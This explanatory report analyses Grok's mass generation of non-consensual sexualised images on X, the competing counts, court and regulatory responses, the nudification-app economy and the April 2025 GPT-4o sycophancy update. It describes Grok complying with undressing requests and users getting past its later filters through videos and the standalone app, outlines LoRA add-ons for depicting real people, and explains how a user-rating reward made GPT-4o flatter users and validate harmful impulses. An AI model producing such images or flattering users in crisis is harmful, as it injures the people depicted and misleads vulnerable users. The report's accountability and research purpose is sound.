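Users could get Grok to undress the person in a photograph with a short, direct request, without a jailbreak or the gradual manipulation used in the McGill audit. AI Forensics argues that xAI therefore cannot call the abuse unforeseeable, since the product did what users openly asked. This argument is hard to rebut, especially because such requests had been accumulating in public for weeks before the surge.

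Grok also published the images it edited. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, describes how people used to make such fakes: they found a tool, obtained a picture of the target, generated the image in private, then posted it somewhere. Each step took some effort and gave the person a chance to give up. On X, a person could do all four with one reply under a woman's photograph.

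The person targeted was often in the same thread. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account for *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the episode, and found that 95% were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. These figures include requests for fact checks, but at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Some of the teenagers in the sample had posted a picture of themselves with a harmless request, and men then added sexual requests underneath.

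It is still disputed whether xAI removed a working safeguard or never built one. A lawsuit by Virginia's attorney general, quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), accuses the company of having "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a lagging product. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) allows for either possibility. Either way, Grok was not set up to refuse the most common requests. Within about two weeks of the surge, X announced a block on these requests, so the company evidently had the technical means to add one.

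The company may have lacked the staff to act quickly. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. A small team can install a good filter, but it has little time to test a new editing feature before millions of people use it. The company also had a commercial reason to be slow. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images.

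### Three counts of the images

Three organisations measured the surge, using overlapping dates and different definitions.

| | AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
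| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Bouchaud collected the images without filtering for content and had one of Google's Gemini models label each one for whether it showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether the person was in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. A check that small would detect a large error but could easily miss one of several percentage points.

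Conger and colleagues took their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. One AI model identified the images containing women, another classified those images as sexual or not, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. The reporters call their estimate conservative.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online abuse, analysed a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million with the help of AI and classed 12,995 as sexualised. From this, it estimated a total of 3,002,712 sexualised images in eleven days, according to its table reproduced by the technology site The Decoder.

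The New York Times's 41% and CCDH's 65% probably differ more because of definitions than measurement. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way, which is close to the Times figure. CCDH also counted men, sexual positions, and people covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

CCDH's definition of revealing clothing includes swimwear, so a picture like Musk's own would count. The news site Newswav reported that it was impossible to tell whether an original photograph was already sexualised or whether the person in it had agreed. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images therefore includes an unknown number that were consensual or changed little. Measuring bare skin also misses some abuse. AI Forensics gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

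### The estimate for children

CCDH's most serious figure, 23,338 sexualised images of children, rests on 101 images in the sample. The calculation is simple:

101 / 20,000 = 0.505%

0.505% of about 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

A different random sample would have contained a slightly different number. The standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* images is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here about 0.05 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.41% to 0.60%, or roughly 18,800 to 27,900 images.

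That range accounts only for sampling error, not for labelling errors, which matter more for a rare category than for a common one. If the analysis had wrongly labelled one image in a thousand as a sexualised picture of a child, and nobody had corrected the mistakes, about 20 of the 101 would be wrong and the total should be about 4,600 lower. Counting any children the analysis missed would raise the total. CCDH counted only people who looked clearly under 18, so it may well have left out older teenagers.

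As a rough comparison, about 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed people who looked 18 or younger, most of them not in minimal attire. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, or about 6,900 images if the same rate held across CCDH's 4.6 million. Most of Bouchaud's dates fall before the peak, so this lower estimate doesn't contradict CCDH's. Both imply thousands of such images in less than two weeks, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 23,338.

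The estimate has also been repeated as if it were more certain than it is. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is the middle of a range. Vergnolle also treats every sexualised image of a child as illegal material, although that depends on the image and on the country's law.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample still accessible on X on 15 January. After X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open the image.

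### From images to people

None of the three counts shows how many people Grok's users targeted, because one person can appear in many pictures. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon speak of millions of victims, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), but the counts do not establish that. On Mr. Deepfakes, formerly one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, 43,000 videos depicted 3,800 people, or about eleven videos each. The ratio on X may have been quite different, because Bouchaud found that only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures.

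These images can nevertheless do harm quickly, because a fake that appears under a woman's own post has already reached her and probably people who know her. Conger and colleagues quote one woman who told the account to delete a sexualised image of her and said that she had not given permission. For evidence of lasting harm, Fontana and colleagues rely on earlier research, including interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which found isolation and damaged relationships as well as immediate distress. Those interviews predate Grok, so they can't show how many of its targets suffered serious harm or for how long, but they make it very likely that some did.

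### A smaller share and a smaller number

AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the account's images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. Estimating how much harm the safeguards prevented would also require the total number of images in each period.

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images the account posted, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen even more steeply than their share. The size of the drop is unknown without a daily total for mid-January. Had the account kept posting about 490,000 images a day, as it did during the surge, a 10% share would have meant 49,000 images of scantily dressed people a day, more than the roughly 35,000 images of every kind that it posted on an average day before the surge. A share can also fall when the number of sexualised images doesn't, as would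 happen if users requested many more images of other kinds.

The cause of the fall is uncertain too. AI Forensics took its second measurement around the day X announced its technical limit and five days after the paywall. X may have switched on filters before announcing them, or the paying users who remained may have wanted different pictures. Public anger and threats of prosecution could also have deterred some people.

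The best later measurement comes from the Delft study. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, after all the January changes. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person depicted.

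The 53% and 3% figures can't be compared to measure a fall in the rate. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, while the Delft team required an explicit request and a matching result, and had no sample from before X's limits. The Delft study does show that the abuse continued on most days for over a month. At most, the limits had made it a small part of the account's image-making, but they had not stopped it.

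Image-making itself also seems to have shrunk. Only 2.5% of the conversations in the Delft collection contained an image by Grok, whereas at least a quarter of the mentions that Bouchaud examined in December contained a request for one. The comparison is rough because it sets finished images against requests, but the difference is large.

Grok's filter may have been better at detecting certain garments than the purpose of an edit. In the days after the January limit, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the Delft sample, only 5% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear. Requests for more revealing clothes (60%) or a sexualised outfit (54%) were more common, and a single conversation could include several such requests. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the original photograph,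 the whole conversation and the finished image together before Grok posts anything.

A simpler safeguard, banning repeat offenders, would also have helped. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine early on could have prevented up to about 310 cases in the sample. X presumably had billing records for most of the users, since by then it had restricted the account's image-making to paying subscribers. The true number of cases on X was surely higher. The researchers had to sample public replies with their own accounts because X had refused their request for access to data.

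### Grok outside the public account

The limit that X announced on 14 January applied to Grok's public account. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, in some cases involving people who appeared to be minors. AI Forensics doesn't explain in its brief how it selected those conversations, so they are evidence of what Grok could make but can't establish how most people used it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, reported that people had also used the standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

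Users could also get around the restrictions by making videos. On 16 January, two days after X's announcement, the Guardian reported that its journalists had turned photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. The journalists could then post the videos on X, apparently without any moderation. A filter on the public account could not prevent this, because the videos were made elsewhere and then uploaded.

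The company says it closed these gaps. Its lawyers later wrote that strict safeguards against showing real people in revealing clothing applied worldwide to the public account, the chat tab and the website by 20 January at the latest. They did not mention the standalone app. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. Some of that content could have been made before the safeguards, which would point to a failure to remove old material rather than a failure to block new material.

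It is unknown how many people moved from the public account to the app or website. If many did, the fall measured on X overstates the benefit to the people in the photographs, although a private fake does not appear under its target's post.

### The Amsterdam ruling

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, challenged the company's assurances in court. It wrote to xAI and X on 4 February, got no reply, and applied for an injunction on 19 February. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) records that on 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without consent. On 9 March, three days before the hearing, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented.

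The companies replied that the chat tab had refused the same prompts when they entered them. The judge found this insufficient. The McGill audit showed that the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time, so a later refusal doesn't disprove an earlier success. Likewise, one video proves that Grok could fail, but not that it often did. The video was enough for an injunction because Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt about whether the measures worked.

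The companies' position on child abuse material was even weaker. They maintained that Grok could not produce it, but also that no system could guarantee complete compliance. They had not tested prompts that mentioned under-age people, arguing that such prompts were forbidden. That prohibition makes this kind of safeguard hard to test, but without testing it the companies could hardly be certain that it worked. Offlimits also submitted a sexualised image of an invented girl whom it took to be about 14. The judge did not decide whether the image was illegal, but held that it cast doubt on the safeguards.

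xAI's broader defence was that users make the images and Grok is merely their tool. The judge did not decide who was liable. Whatever the answer, the ruling reasons, xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. On 26 March the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or offering child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while xAI is in breach. Each of the three companies in the case faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day of non-compliance, up to €10 million.

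The order leaves xAI to work out how to comply. Grok cannot check consent, so the obvious method is to refuse every edit that undresses a real person. This would also block people who want such a picture of themselves, but that seems a minor loss, since only 57 of the 1,526 requests in the Delft sample even purported to come from the person in the picture.

### Open cases in Britain, the EU and the United States

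Regulators have moved more slowly than the Dutch court, which ruled five weeks after Offlimits applied. Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January and had reached no findings by its latest update, on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator has narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes open pornography that X was supposed to restrict, a fault unrelated to the reports about Grok. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the questions about children's access to harmful content.

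Narrowing the case should speed it up while keeping the central issue. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. It can impose fines and, in serious cases, ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a platform or internet providers to block it. The Online Safety Act does not cover everything the standalone Grok service does, so even a finding against X would leave part of the problem unaddressed.

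The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January into whether X had met its duty under the Digital Services Act to assess and reduce the risks from Grok. The Commission said these risks "appear to have materialised". Vergnolle treats the case as still undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the Act assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X had to assess it. If the Commission accepts a narrower view of what X must assess, a platform could avoid assessing its riskiest feature by assigning it to a sister company.

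AI Forensics also argues that pressure on X alone could push the same capability onto Grok's own website and app, which had fewer duties because the Digital Services Act did not cover them in January. The EU's new ban on AI systems for making such images narrows that gap because it applies to the AI system wherever people use it.

The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence on 23 November under state consumer-protection laws over how the companies designed and launched Grok. In a statement that Rankin reports, SpaceX Super Intelligence called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither this nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place on X or in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and informs the police. Its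 description of bad actors finding ways to misuse Grok is hard to reconcile with the weeks in which the account publicly complied with plain requests.

The company has consistently held users responsible. In January, an X spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to the news site TechSpot. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that plaintiffs in other suits were arguing that the company was responsible. Pursuing users may deter some of them, but it starts after the image exists. A refusal by Grok would have protected the same child earlier and with less burden on everyone.

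Two other cases could settle whether a court or legislature may require the safeguard itself. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a law that forbids websites, apps and other services from letting people make fake nudes of identifiable people without their consent, arguing that it is too broad and violates the constitutional right to free speech. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, which took effect on 1 August, while the case continues (PCWPlus.hu, *Nem sikerült felfüggesztenie az xAI-nak Minnesota szexuális deepfake-eket tiltó törvényét*).

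## Nudification apps and open image models

Nudification is the use of AI to turn a picture of a clothed real person into a nude or sexualised one. The large providers' image tools mostly block it, so specialised websites and apps sell it. The user uploads a photograph, and the software replaces the clothes with an invented body. The first few pictures are usually free, and more cost about a dollar or less each.

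The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 nudification websites through ordinary search engines in March 2026. Some advertise themselves as undressing tools and promise pictures of "any woman". Others are face-swap, clothes-changing or general image editors that lack a safeguard against nudification. Of the 163 sites that seemed open to British users on 1 April, two checked that visitors were adults, 61 only asked them to click a button to confirm it, and 100 did neither. The researchers also found at least 36 bots that make nudified pictures inside the messaging app Telegram. Some bots' terms forbid pictures of minors or require the subject's consent, but none of the bots the researchers examined seemed able to enforce these terms.

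People with a powerful home computer can do without these services. They can download an open-weight image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and run it with no filter on the output. To make it depict a particular person, they train a small add-on through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each layer of the model contains a large table of numbers, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged, learns two much narrower tables, *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

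*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds nine million numbers. An add-on with 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A* holds 96,000, about 1% as many, so it takes little computing power to train and is easy to share. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes could be enough to train one.

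### The companies these services depend on

Nudification sites rent most of the services they need from ordinary companies. Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined 85 sites in 2025 and found that 62 seemed to use Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery (*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*). App stores also distribute nudification tools. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026).

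| Supplier | Evidence of its role | Safeguard it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model makers and model-hosting sites | 34,439 add-ons for depicting real people on one site, Civitai (Hawkins and colleagues) | Filter nudity from training data; remove models of people who have not consented |
| Web delivery firms and domain registrars | Cloudflare delivers 104 of 181 sites (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | Drop the customer |
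| Log-in services | Google sign-on at 53 of 85 sites (Lakatos and Mantzarlis) | Withdraw the log-in |
| Payment firms | Square's name or code on 39 of 181 sites, PayPal's on 20 (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | Refuse the merchant and any intermediary acting for it |
| Social networks and advertising sellers | 10.2 million visits to the ten largest sites in three months (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | Verify advertisers; block links |
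| Search engines | 40.3 million visits to the same ten sites (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | Remove the sites from results |
| App stores | 102 listings across two stores (Campaign for Accountability) | Test what an app produces before listing it |

The payment row is uncertain because a logo on a checkout page doesn't prove that the firm handles the money. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites more closely and found "pay by card" buttons that led to cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a card company to recognise the merchant. At least four of the 28 took Telegram's in-app currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. The institute found no evidence that the mainstream payment firms knew what they were supporting.

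There are also fewer operators than sites. Among the 28 sites, shared icons pointed to at least 12 groups under common control, and other groups shared servers or contact addresses. If an operator with several sites loses one, it can send its customers to another. Telegram bots similarly post links to their replacements in case Telegram removes them.

### Visits, revenue and downloads

The 181 sites together had about 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That total probably counts people once for each site they visited, and it includes visitors who made nothing.

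The choice of sites affects traffic estimates even more. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudification sites in October 2025. The ten largest sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list had 161 million visits in the three months from December, or about 54 million a month. This fivefold difference is probably mostly due to the institute's broader list, which includes face-swap and general editing tools. Growth can hardly explain it over so short a time.

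*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind these images, cites Indicator's revenue estimate of over $36 million for the nudification economy. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue for mobile apps. These figures cover every use of the apps, including by people who installed a face-swap app to put a friend into a film scene.

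In the Oxford count, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Downloads don't measure how many people used the models or how many images they made, since one downloaded model can produce any number of images or none. The tag also doesn't prove a sexual purpose. Only 14.5% of the models also had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", though Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid such words. The researchers checked roughly 2,080 models of real people by hand on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, and found that 96% depicted women. The people described as celebrities included someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

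### Counts of victims and of abuse images

Surveys come closest to measuring how many people these tools affect. Thorn, an American child-safety non-profit, found that 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been targets of deepfake nudes, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, cites a UNICEF survey that estimated 1.2 million children had been targets across 11 countries, including one child in 25 in some of them. In a Save the Children survey in Spain that Lakatos and Mantzarlis mention, one in five young people said they had been targets as minors.

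Differences between countries may partly explain that range, but the surveys probably also asked different questions and covered different periods. All of them miss children who don't know that a picture exists. Separately, 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. That figure measures awareness, and many students may have heard of the same case.

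The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, or 2.8 times as many per month (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. The count covers still images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*, 2026). With videos included, the 2025 total was 8,029 (IWF, *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026).

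These counts include only images that analysts found, so the true number in circulation is certainly higher, and some of the growth may come from more searching. IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) gives a rise of 26,362% in AI videos in 2025, to 3,440. That percentage is easy to misread because the implied number found the year before is just 13.

British under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, which the charity IWF runs with the counselling service Childline. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 that included at least one picture the child believed was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. In 268 of the 420, the imagery met the legal threshold for abuse material. AI may not have made every fake, because the category includes all kinds of digital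 manipulation. But each report comes from a child who knows about the picture and fears it will spread. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, says that children who talk to Childline about such images are often frightened and ashamed.

Many adult targets are private people too. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 sexual fakes on the anonymous message board 4chan. They found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Those studies examined dedicated platforms and model collections, so some of the difference may reflect where the researchers looked. The images can be used to attack people as well as for pornography. In one post that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found, a user asked others to share images of a teacher in order to threaten her job.

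### Lawsuits, advertising and payments

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024. Mantzarlis reports that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants, settled with two and expected to win by default against at least three others. Eleven sites had shut down, at least in California. But a month later, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 nudification sites.

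A regional shutdown also gives only partial protection. Ofcom fined Itai Tech, one of the defendants, £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to keep children away from pornography on a site it runs. The company blocked British visitors. This keeps British children from using the site, but a user in another country can still upload a British child's photograph.

In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced measures against nudification apps and sued the company behind one advertiser, CrushAI. Indicator still found at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudification tools on Meta's networks after 10 September, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. These totals partly reflect how hard journalists search, but they show that the ads kept getting through. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that pages with stock or AI-generated profile pictures posted one identical ad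 more than 600 times between April and July 2025. Meta removed some copies, while others seem to have run for months. Suing one advertiser does little when another can set up a new page in minutes, so verifying who is behind an account would probably achieve more. X has a similar problem with unpaid promotion. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* identified about 45,000 probably automated accounts that had promoted a single service there since April 2025.

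Payment firms pressured Civitai in 2025. The site already forbade sexual depictions of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues found that it applied the rule to the sample pictures on a model's page and not to what the model could make. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people altogether. It also lost mainstream card processing and turned to cryptocurrency (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*). The pressure changed the rules of the largest known host, but its effect on use is unclear because the Oxford count ended in December 2024. At least some of the trade survived, since between December 2025 and March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 467 posts, mostly from 4chan, that mentioned a model-hosting site where users often share links.

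Indicator found that total visits to the ten sites it tracked were 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier, and visits to one of the best-known services had more than doubled. Image models improved during the same period, so traffic might have grown faster without the pressure on these sites.

### After Mr. Deepfakes closed

Mr. Deepfakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, closed in early May 2025 when a service provider permanently withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which bans the publication of such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened next on 4chan and on two other sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

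They used a method called synthetic control. On each site, they combined the sections for other kinds of pornography into a weighted mixture whose weekly activity matched that of the section for fakes before the closure. They then treated the mixture as an estimate of what would have happened without the closure and the new law. The estimated effect in week *t* is

*Y*(*t*) − Σ *w*ⱼ*X*ⱼ(*t*)

where *Y* is the number of posts in the fakes section, *X*ⱼ is the number in comparison section *j*, and the weights *w*ⱼ are at least zero and add up to 1.

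Activity rose on all three sites. Website A's fakes section averaged 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than estimated. Website B's section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts and 11 contributors. 4chan's board for adult requests gained 3,294 posts. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% were requests for sexual fakes, mostly of people such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

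To test whether chance could explain the gains, the researchers repeated the calculation as if each comparison section had been the affected one. For each gain, the section that was actually affected departed furthest from its estimate, relative to how well the two had matched before. For Website A, that gives a *p*-value of 1 in 27, or 0.037. The 4chan result is weaker because the test used only ten boards in all, so the *p*-value could not be below 0.1. Two other categories on Website B, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no significant change.

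Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites, but their figures suggest that something else was happening too. Mr. Deepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number, so its new posts can't all have been diverted from Mr. Deepfakes. Its growth also began in mid-March, before the closure. Better AI tools may have increased the number of fakes everywhere, and a comparison with ordinary pornography would not correct for that. The study is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce posting on these three sites, but weaker evidence of where the closed site's users went. It also measures posting rather than viewing, and only 1,880 people had ever contributed media to Mr. Deepfakes.

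Mr. Deepfakes itself is an older and clearer case of a community moving. The site opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

### Ofcom's image matching and the Commission's questions

Ofcom's main measure against intimate-image abuse is hash matching, which applies to images that already exist. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) explains that software converts a harmful image into a digital fingerprint, or hash. Platforms can compare uploads with a list of these hashes. Someone who has a copy of an intimate image of themselves can use StopNCII to hash it on their own device, without sending the image to anyone.

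Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until 30 September to adopt the method or prove that something else works equally well. By late October, it had contacted 25 high-risk services and begun investigating the providers of two adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were installing StopNCII's system, while others had blocked British users.

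Hash matching can spare a victim from reporting the same picture repeatedly. But it does nothing about a fake the victim has never seen, and a new fake made from the same photograph may not match the old hash. Britain has therefore also made it an offence to supply nudification tools, under the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue considers it too early to judge the law's effect.

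On 2 December, the day the EU's ban on nudification systems took effect, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Commission did not accuse the companies of breaking the law in these requests.

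Search may be the most useful target. It brought 25% of the visits to the ten largest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, compared with 3.6% from social networks and 2.7% from display ads. More than half of the visits were direct, typically from people who already had the address, and delisting would not stop those visits. But many of those people must have found the site somewhere first, so removing it from search results could reduce new users by more than the 25% figure suggests.

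The app stores had already changed by the time the Commission wrote. In April, Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026) found that the stores' ads and search suggestions were steering people towards nudification apps. Using the same common search terms, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found numerous apps in March and none in June. However, keyword searches miss less obvious cases, such as a photo editor that never mentions undressing people but will do it on request. To find those, a store would have to test the app with a photograph of a consenting adult.

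### Whether bans only move users

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on the 2018 US laws against online sex trafficking as evidence for the view that bans only move users. Within months of two large sex advertising sites closing, the number of advertisements had risen and more people were visiting sites outside US jurisdiction.

This evidence mostly concerns committed users. A man who posts fakes every week has learned the tools, knows the other forums and has a reason to move to them. The nudification sites' tens of millions of monthly visitors probably include many who are much less committed, such as a schoolboy who sees an ad and has a classmate's picture on his phone.

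Grok provides the best evidence that ease of access matters to such people. In December 2025, undressing sites were already cheap and appeared on the first page of search results, yet Grok produced millions of sexualised pictures of real women within days once users could request them by replying to a post on X. Part of the attraction was humiliating the woman under her own post, which a private website cannot offer, but the product's design made that easy too.

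Attempts fell sharply after X's limits. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November and 1 April that asked for changes to a woman's clothing or appearance. Most appeared between late December and 11 January, compared with about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Fading publicity may explain some of the fall, and some users may have switched to nudification sites. The institute's visitor figures for the 181 sites are a four-month average, so they can't show whether those sites gained users when Grok became stricter.

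The Oxford study offers weaker support from open models. Uploads of models depicting real people jumped in August 2024, when the release of Flux made better results easier to get. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such models to Civitai, almost half had uploaded only one, while one had uploaded 975. Site rules may also matter. Hugging Face forbade content showing people without their consent, and 0.3% of the Stable Diffusion models checked there depicted real people, compared with 11% on Civitai, which had no such rule at the time. The rule may explain only part of the gap, because the two sites attract different users.

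Closing a single forum therefore seems to do little to stop committed users, but restrictions in search engines, app stores and mainstream chatbots probably reduce casual use. The size of that reduction is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by comparing monthly app downloads and website visits before and after the app stores' clean-up in spring 2026.

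## ChatGPT and users in crisis

Some people tell ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, about suicidal thoughts, delusions or abuse at home, often while asking for help with something else. The person at risk is the user, unlike with fake nudes, where the victim has usually never used the product. Normally nobody else sees the conversation.

OpenAI has admitted that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT weakened its protection against sycophancy. The parents of Adam Raine, after whom California named Adam's Law, accuse the company of also relaxing its rules on self-harm before he died that month.

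### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

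The fault began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to produce more of what scored well. The signals cover questions such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total reward is

*R* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

where each *s* is the score from one signal and each *w* is its weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a candid response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the candid response wins. If user ratings get 30% of the weight, the flattering response wins by 0.69 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same effect: the changes in the update weakened the main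 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about a response when they read it, but the advice may turn out quite differently.

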